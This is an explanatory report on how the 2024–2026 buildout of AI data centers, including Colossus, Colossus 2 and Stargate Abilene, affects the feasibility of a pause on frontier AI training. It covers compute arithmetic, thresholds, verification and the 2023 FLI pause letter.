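# How the data-center buildout of 2024 to 2026 changed the feasibility of an AI pause

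## What a pause must do, and how compute is measured

An AI pause is a deliberate stop, for a set time or until some condition is met, to training AI models beyond a stated level. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI labs for a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Pacing is a weaker measure that slows the advance of the most capable models without stopping it. Both ideas concern frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date, and both depend on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models.

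Since the letter, companies and governments have built, or committed to build, far larger computing sites. *AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the highest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Whether this made a pause easier or harder depends on what a proposal tries to stop, and on some arithmetic about chips.

### Training and inference

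Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs a finished one. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, chips process text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of one), compare the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a large share of the text on the internet. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips calculate one token after another until the answer is complete.

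Compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, gives a rule of thumb for most language models. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working back through it to correct the weights takes about 4 more. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, and inference takes a third as much per token.

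Training a model takes far more compute than answering a question because it processes far more tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so it uses about 810 billion FLOP per token, or about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) for a 120-token answer. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives the same figure for a typical chatbot response. He puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to a trillion such responses.

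A few chips can run a finished model. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models serving Kimi K2.6, a leading open model of 2026, on racks of 72 linked chips. Training is out of reach for equipment of that size. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and at realistic efficiency one H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

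Developers divide a large training run among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for months. The chips all work on the same set of weights and must exchange results constantly, so they need fast links to keep expensive hardware from sitting idle. Developers have therefore mostly trained in one place, with chips packed close together. Even there, delays in memory and networking keep chips below half their theoretical speed. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50%, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) includes Meta's reported figure of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1.

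### From chips to FLOP, and from chips to megawatts

Four numbers give the size of a run: chips × speed × time × utilization = FLOP. Take 30,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

30,000 × 989 trillion × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A developer who wants a larger run can raise any of the four, and developers have raised several at once. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips.

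Since companies use many kinds of AI chip, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy, since it compares specifications on paper. It is weakest for inference, where memory and the links between chips also matter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, for example, that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

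Analysts state the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), partly because outsiders often cannot see how many chips a building holds but can estimate its electricity supply from permits, company statements and the cooling equipment outside. Another reason is that electricity largely determines where a big site can be built. An H100 chip draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A one-gigawatt site could thus power roughly 730,000 H100s.

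Power is an imperfect measure of compute because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a gigawatt of newer chips provides considerably more compute. Some published figures also count only the power of the computing equipment, while others count the power of the whole facility, which is 20 to 50% higher according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

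### Compute thresholds and why they age

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or a cluster size, above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that number when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discussed the order. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about five times that amount, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

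The limits that campaigners and researchers now propose lie far apart. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected those that would prohibit a run outright and found values from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The formula above turns these limits into hardware, again at 40% utilization:

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Power of a site with that many H100s | Time for a site with 100,000 H100s |
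|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 290 | 0.4 MW | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | about 2,900 | 4 MW | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | 40 MW | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | about 290,000 | 400 MW | 290 days |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, and Epoch AI understands that major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers, so the actual times could be about half as long.

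Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed threshold, because better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability. If they cut this requirement tenfold, a regulator would have to lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ to keep the same capability out of reach, and the site to look for would shrink from 40 MW to 4 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialized models could be dangerous even if trained with very little compute.

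### Why training is easier to restrict than inference

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can act on compute more easily than on data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are detectable, suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, anyone with access to the chips can count them, and very few companies make them. All four reasons apply most strongly to a frontier training run, which uses a great many chips in a few places for months before the model exists.

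A model is much harder to regulate after training, because it is then a file, and someone who copies or steals it can use it without a large cluster. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once dangerous systems exist, rules on training lose much of their relevance and governments have to control inference instead. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt.

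Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes enormous amounts of hardware, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that inference used most of the world's AI compute. A government could find and close a service of that size, but would struggle to do the same with a single copy running on eight chips. Post-training, the further training that makes a finished base model more useful or more capable, usually needs much less compute than the original run, so it can fall below a limit written for large runs. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined therefore has a separate, lower limit for post-training.

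### Four things a proposal can try to stop

Proposals to pause or pace AI differ first in what they restrict. The most direct ones restrict training itself, usually through a compute threshold. Such a rule lets inference continue, so companies keep their customers and income. It also leaves most research unrestricted. Ostrovsky reports that companies spend many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final training run; for OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run took less than a quarter of research compute.

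A proposal can also restrict the use of chips for research. If experiments continue, algorithms will keep improving, and the limit on training will have to keep falling. But experiments can be small and look much like other computing. The measures that Barnett and colleagues list are intrusive and include tracking key researchers, banning particular lines of research and monitoring researchers' computers.

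Others want to stop the construction of new data centers. This is hard to hide, since a large data center takes a few thousand workers and around two years to build, and needs permits and electricity that some authority must grant. But a construction halt would not affect installed compute, meaning all AI chips already in place and able to run, whoever owns them. Developers could keep training in their existing data centers.

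Chip production is the most concentrated part of the supply chain. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan; three companies supply most of their high-bandwidth memory; and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could easily verify a moratorium on production, because inspectors would only have to confirm that factories are idle, without knowing what anyone computes. They add that a moratorium's effect depends on how soon it starts. Like a construction halt, it stops the stock of compute from growing but does not reduce it.

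### Five questions to ask of every proposal

A limit at the frontier seems to require only a few developers to comply, but it may also have to bind the owners of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI). Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The leading developers also do not use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, anyone with a few hundred good chips would also need to comply.

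It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. But the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 2.5 million of some 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through the end of 2025.

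Dividing the compute limit by a cluster's real speed gives the time a violator would need to reach it, as in the table's last column. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the low end of that range would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly ten months, and one at the high end in roughly one month. Some later proposals are based on explicit models of the response window, which is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly starts to break an agreement. A long pause can shorten this window through compute overhang, which is compute that accumulates while training is restricted and allows a sudden jump when the restriction ends or someone breaks it.

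Those who pause give up some of the return on large investments. Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and Epoch AI (2025) puts the typical investment at $29 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI also estimates that a median of 3.9 years pass between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, so a one-year pause could use up about a quarter of that time. Owners lose less if they can switch their chips to inference, and how much less depends on the number of paying customers.

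*Who would have to agree?* Those who must comply with a rule are often not those whose consent makes it binding. A company can stop its own training run without asking anyone. A government can bind the companies on its territory. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the hardware. An agreement to halt chip production would also involve Taiwan and the Netherlands. Technical studies tend to leave this question aside, though Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may defeat an agreement before any technical limit does.

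The buildout can help a proposal on one of these questions and hurt it on another. Anyone with satellite images can find the cooling equipment at a one-gigawatt site, which helps with locating chips. But the same site, filled with H100s, could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in four days, and its owner has some $29 billion at stake. Few companies can afford such a site, so the number of parties at the very top stays low. But older chips remain in wide use after the frontier has moved on, in smaller buildings that satellites cannot tell apart from ordinary ones. Barnett and colleagues expect AI hardware to become only harder to track with delay.

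## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

The letter that made an AI pause a public question came before most of the buildout. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22 and appeared a week later, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Elon Musk was its main funder, according to the EU transparency register entry cited in DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By the day after publication, more than 1,300 people had signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak but nobody from OpenAI, according to *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023).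 By September the count had passed 30,000.

### What the letter asked for

The letter asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, starting at once and lasting no less than half a year. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors." If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium." The demand covered only training, so companies could keep selling their existing models and continue other research, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained two days after the letter was published.

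The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." Independent experts would audit the results. Meanwhile, governments would set up AI regulators, track large pools of compute, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. The signatories cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute. They argued that this point had come.

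The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4." A lab can plan a training run's compute in advance but learns what the model can do only during and after training, so a limit on power is hard to apply before a run begins. OpenAI had also not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, and its technical report omitted details that such reports usually contain (Akhil 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). Any other lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit.

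In its FAQs, the institute proposed using training compute to measure a model's power, since most researchers considered it a good proxy. A pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold," but the institute did not specify the threshold. It also restated the demand as a pause on models *larger* than GPT-4, which is a different test because algorithmic progress can make a model more powerful without making it larger.

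The letter also did not specify who the key actors were, who would check on them or how. A lab could not tell whether it had to stop a training run already under way, or whether further training of a finished model counted. The end date was also unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief published in April, describes the demand as a pause until labs have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take far longer than six months.

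The brief goes further on verification, recommending that governments monitor how data centers use their compute, make access to large amounts of it conditional on a risk assessment, and require chip firmware that can alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. No government had any of this in place in April 2023, so none could have verified a pause that was supposed to begin immediately.

### The compute of early 2023

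All figures for GPT-4's training are outside estimates or unofficial reports. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts the run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure low-precision. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, puts the hardware at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, at $10,000 each. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the duration as 90 to 100 days.

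These numbers are consistent. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days would reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 33% utilization, which is within the usual range. But this is weak evidence that the numbers are correct, because Epoch AI also derived its estimate from the hardware and the duration.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware, including servers and networking, cost $800 million to buy. It puts the cost of the run itself at about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The second figure is much smaller because a cluster remains useful for years after a three-month run.

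*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the best public list of large clusters. It covers 500 systems, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that these make up only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They tentatively place GPT-4's training at a Microsoft site in Iowa. In 2019, Summit, at a US government laboratory, had the most chips of the leading systems, with 27,648, and required 13 MW of power. China's Sunway OceanLight was the first to exceed 100,000 chips, though Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether its processors should count as AI chips. No system in the data needed more than 100 MW until 2024.

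Pilz and colleagues find that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. If their list misses any systems, the true largest could only be bigger than the one they report. So when the letter appeared, the hardware for a run well beyond GPT-4 either existed or was close, and system size alone did not limit the labs.

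Few organizations could have attempted such a training run. The institute's FAQs refer to "a very small pool of actors," and Cottier and colleagues mention a handful of large companies and government institutions, but neither gives a count. The April brief includes a chart, based on an early Epoch AI estimate, in which GPT-4 used about 700% more compute than the next-largest model. *Report on frontier model training* describes GPT-4 as the only publicly acknowledged model in its class when the report was written. By the end of 2023, two more companies had published models of roughly that scale. Inflection AI, a start-up, reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, again with low precision.

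The largest technology firms could pay for such hardware many times over. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together reported spending roughly $150 billion on property and equipment for 2022 and roughly $140 billion for 2023 (Microsoft's fiscal years end in June). Those totals cover far more than AI, and Amazon's share, the largest, includes warehouses. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million, about half of one percent of the 2022 total.

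### Objections in the spring of 2023

**Enforcement.** The letter could not make any lab stop, and a lab that stopped alone would fall behind those that did not. Mathews doubted that the request was realistic for companies that had invested billions of dollars in their models. Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, Google's AI research group, wrote that only governments could stop every team from scaling up, and that doing so would be bad policy. Akhil also raised doubts in the institute's own newsletter. After describing the physicists who petitioned in 1945 against using the atomic bomb on Japan, he asked how likely labs under commercial and geopolitical pressure were to pause.

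The organizers answered that competitive pressure was the reason to act together. They believed the labs would like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to continue. A lab that trusted the others might have joined for that reason, but it would have had no way to check whether they had kept their word. Governments also showed little sign of imposing a moratorium, which was the fallback. On the day the letter appeared, the British government published a paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation," and EU lawmakers were still negotiating their AI Act.

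Critics also expected a pause to let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. The compute figures support the first half of the reply. GPT-4 had a wide lead in estimated training compute, and since October 2022 the United States had required licenses to export advanced chips to certain destinations, chiefly China. But the April brief reports that companies in the restricted countries were getting around the controls by training models on chips rented from cloud providers. Pilz and colleagues find that China held about 40% of the AI supercomputer performance in their data at the start of 2022, but they cannot tell whether this share was real or a result of thin coverage.

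But the reply works only for a short pause, and the organizers conceded in the same FAQs that the governance measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months." A pause that lasted until those measures were ready would give rivals the time the institute said they lacked.

The possibility of secret domestic training was harder to address. A lab could have run a prohibited job in a known data center, and outsiders would have seen the same building drawing roughly the same power. The April brief argued for monitoring compute on much the same grounds as Sastry and colleagues did a year later, but no monitoring system existed in 2023.

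Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University, told reporters that statements like the letter were meant to raise hype, and she wanted more transparency instead of a pause. Other critics said the letter focused on the wrong risks. The first work it cites is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and its authors responded within days that regulators should concentrate on harms already occurring, such as exploitative labor practices. The institute replied that the two concerns were compatible. It said it took discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power seriously, and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act.

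That reply deals with the charge of indifference. But a training pause would have done little about present harms, because it would have left GPT-4 on the market. It also could not have recalled models that were already outside their developers' control. Akhil's newsletter mentions that Meta's LLaMA had leaked within days of its release and could run on a personal computer.

### The letter and the five questions

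At first, perhaps a handful of developers and the cloud companies that housed their chips would have had to comply with a pause. That number would have grown if regulators had set the limit at GPT-4's estimated compute. With H100s, which were just coming into wide use, a training run of that size takes about 6,000 chips for 100 days at 40% utilization. Pilz and colleagues cite public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023, enough for some 80 such clusters.

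A cluster of 25,000 A100s at 400 watts each would draw roughly 20 MW, using Epoch AI's overheads for H100 servers. That is about twice the size that satellite searches can reliably detect. The 6,000 H100s that could do the same work need only about 8.5 MW, so a satellite search might have missed them. Finding the building would not have shown outsiders what its chips were computing.

OpenAI's cluster could have repeated the GPT-4 training run in about three months, so a lab with similar hardware could have started in secret after the letter and finished before the six months were over. Data centers have since grown much larger. In December 2025, Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

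Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrive, or about 15% in six months. For hardware that cost $800 million, a six-month pause would therefore have cost the owner at most $120 million, and less if the owner used the chips for inference, as the letter allowed. A lab would have worried more about its position against competitors, which is much harder to price.

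A voluntary pause needed only a few companies, most of them American, to agree. The moratorium meant to replace it needed governments to create new powers, and covering "all key actors" would have taken more than one government.

### What the labs did

No lab announced that it had stopped a larger training run because of the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was describing OpenAI's existing plans and did not commit to a pause. On May 30, the institute wrote in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought competition had intensified. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

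Google very probably trained a model larger than GPT-4 during the six months. It presented Gemini 1.0 Ultra in early December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the model took more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4. If the run took as long as GPT-4's, it must have begun by early September, even if Google did no testing between training and announcement. The missing definition mattered for Inflection-2, which used about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so a compute limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed it.

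A lab may have quietly delayed a training run, but outsiders could not have known, because the pause never had the public verification the letter called for.

The institute reviewed the six months since the letter in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), listing a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, countered that no new laws had passed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but would not say when or how one might happen. *Debate series*, which introduced a set of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, calls the letter unlikely to produce a pause but credits it with drawing substantial attention to slowing AI.

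By then the institute was asking governments for mandatory registration of large accumulations of compute, audits of powerful systems, and licenses that developers would receive only after proving their systems safe.

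## Colossus and Stargate Abilene: the growth of training clusters

xAI switched on its Colossus cluster fourteen months after Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, announced the company. Colossus had about thirteen times the peak speed of the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4. xAI followed it with a larger cluster, Colossus 2, also in the Memphis area on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. Over the same period, the developer Crusoe was building a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, the first site of the Stargate data-center program.

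### Colossus

xAI put Colossus in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the start of construction in late April 2024. On September 2, Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100 chips online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment needed 139 MW at that point and that the site had cost $5.3 billion.

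Colossus had 200,000 chips by February 2025, and in July xAI added 30,000 of a newer Nvidia model, the B200. This brought the site to about 276,000 H100-equivalents, with a power capacity of 340 MW and a cost of $12.9 billion. xAI used Colossus to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s could do that much computation in about 73 days, so the estimate is consistent with the hardware.

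SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Three months later Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to rent all the compute at Colossus. Epoch AI expects no further growth there.

### Colossus 2

Workers began clearing land for the second site at the end of February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes three clusters there. The first had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, and drew 210 MW. The second had 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips and drew 220 MW. SpaceX planned at least 220,000 more GB300s for the third. Epoch AI judges from the cooling equipment and gas turbines that the first cluster was running by October 2025, the second by April 2026 and the third by June. The site then had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI put its cost at $35.8 billion.

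SpaceX says it is training its next models, including Grok 5, on Colossus 2. It also rents out part of the site. Willison (2026) quotes a passage of the prospectus in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Memphis sites. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, most of it from renting compute to customers such as Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. Either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice, so a pause that left rented chips idle would threaten the income that pays for them.

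Electricity was harder to get than chips. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have expected faster approval there. Environmental and civil rights groups objected to 27 turbines that they said had no permits. Mississippi regulators then permitted 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW, and campaigners sued. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electricity supplier, connected Colossus 2 to its grid only in late 2026 (Skidmore 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm this.

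According to SpaceX's accounts, its AI capital spending, which covers both sites, was $463 million in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025, and $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company says it will pay for further expansion with both debt and new shares.

### Stargate Abilene

Work at Abilene had been under way for eight months when OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building was fully running in late September 2025, the second in December, and the third and fourth in May 2026. An Oracle executive said on September 10 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, to its customer.

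The dates for the last two buildings are less certain because Oracle gave none. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had in September 2025. Building 3 was running about seven months later, so Epoch AI assumes that Buildings 7 and 8 were running by early November 2026. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the campus's only user but does not name any model trained there.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then joined Crusoe in developing the adjacent 900 MW site.

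The megawatts in this comparison cover computing equipment only.

| | Colossus | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of site work | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First cluster running | September 2024 | October 2025 | September 2025 |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 276,000 (340 MW) | 278,000 (239 MW) | 255,000 (206 MW) |
| H100-equivalents, mid-June 2026 | 276,000 (340 MW) | 1,112,000 (946 MW) | 509,000 (412 MW) |
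| H100-equivalents, end of November 2026 | 276,000 (340 MW) | 1,475,000 (1,246 MW) | 1,019,000 (824 MW) |
| Estimated cost | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion (June 2026) | $31.2 billion |
| Chip owner | SpaceX | SpaceX | Oracle |
| Users | Anthropic | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | OpenAI |

All these sizes are Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its ranking also changes quickly. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, ranked first in early November with 1,037 MW, but by the end of the month Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 and moved it to the top. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but fewer H100-equivalents, because Amazon's own chips do less computation per watt.

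### Building time and a six-month pause

xAI reported building Colossus in 122 days, about two-thirds of the six-month pause the letter asked for. The letter did not restrict construction, so a company that began a similar project on the first day of the pause could have finished two months before the end, with a cluster about thirteen times as fast as the one used to train GPT-4. In 2023, however, the company would have struggled to get the chips, because 100,000 H100s were about a fifth of that year's estimated shipments.

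But the 122 days do not cover the whole project. A shell company bought the factory in December 2023, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article by infrastructureresearch. Counting from then, the first cluster took about nine months. The building already had a roof, walls and water supply when xAI arrived, but its grid connection was only 8 MW. In July 2024 the local utility agreed to raise it to 50 MW and later to 150 MW, but the Tennessee Valley Authority did not approve the full amount until November. So in September, either gas turbines supplied most of the electricity for the 139 MW of equipment, or much of the equipment was idle.

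xAI's account of the next expansion has a similar gap. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company says it doubled the cluster in 92 days after the first 122, a total of 214 days, but its own timeline shows 276 days between groundbreaking and the full 200,000 chips.

The build time for Colossus 2 depends just as much on when the count begins. SpaceX gives 91 days for the first cluster, but by Epoch AI's dates, 233 days passed between land clearing and operation. The Bisnow article *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis counted six months to the first 200 MW, and about 15 months for comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Abilene took a similar 16 months from land clearing to the first working building. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land.

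A six-month pause is too short for most companies to build a large site from nothing, but long enough to finish one already under construction. SpaceX says it brought the second Colossus 2 cluster online in 64 days once the first was in place. Colossus 2 grew fourfold between mid-December 2025 and mid-June 2026, and Abilene tripled between March and September 2026. If a six-month training pause had covered either period, the developer using the site would have resumed training with three or four times as much compute there as when it stopped.

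### How long a GPT-4-sized run takes

Solved for time, the formula for the size of a training run becomes:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization)

GPT-4's cluster, with 25,000 A100 chips at 312 trillion FLOP per second each, would need the following for the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.33) ≈ 8.2 million seconds, or 94 days

Using the same 33% utilization for the newer sites isolates the effect of the hardware. Abilene counts as the gigawatt site because its 824 MW of computing equipment needs 1.0 to 1.2 GW including cooling and other overheads.

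| Hardware | Chips | Combined peak speed (FLOP per second) | Time for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster (outside estimate) | 25,000 A100s | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 94 days |
| Colossus, September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 days |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 12 hours |

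At 40% utilization, the rate used in the earlier table of compute limits, these times fall to 78 days, 6 days, 14 hours and 10 hours. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would roughly halve the times at the three newer sites, but the A100 has no comparable mode.

The least realistic assumption is that every chip on a site works on the same run. Epoch AI warns that operators often divide a data center among several jobs or users. A developer would also have little reason to spread such a small run over a million chips, since each chip would compute little between exchanges of results and spend more of its time waiting. But one of Abilene's eight buildings alone, with about 127,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the run in six days.

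The calculation also leaves out the other work needed to produce a model, such as preparing data, testing ideas on smaller models and post-training. More chips shorten some of this work, but not safety testing or the time researchers need to decide what to try next. A lab with Abilene could not produce a new GPT-4-class model every day, even though it could repeat the training computation that often.

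### 2023 and 2026 side by side

By Epoch AI's count, the compute at the world's biggest AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The two Memphis sites fit this rate. Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 in November 2026, nearly four doublings in 27 months. Power has doubled more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

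The four largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, paid for much of this growth. Their capital spending rose from roughly $140 billion in 2023 to $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Motley Fool figures cited by Quartz (2026). Quartz gave a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, and after first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the companies' planned spending for the year at about $725 billion. All these totals include spending on things other than AI, and they exclude SpaceX and Oracle, which own the chips at the sites above.

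| | 2023 | 2026 | Plans for 2027 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | GPT-4's cluster as a reference point: about 7,900 H100-equivalents, 20 MW; larger systems probably existed | Colossus 2: 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 1,246 MW | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin: 2,263 MW in 2028 |
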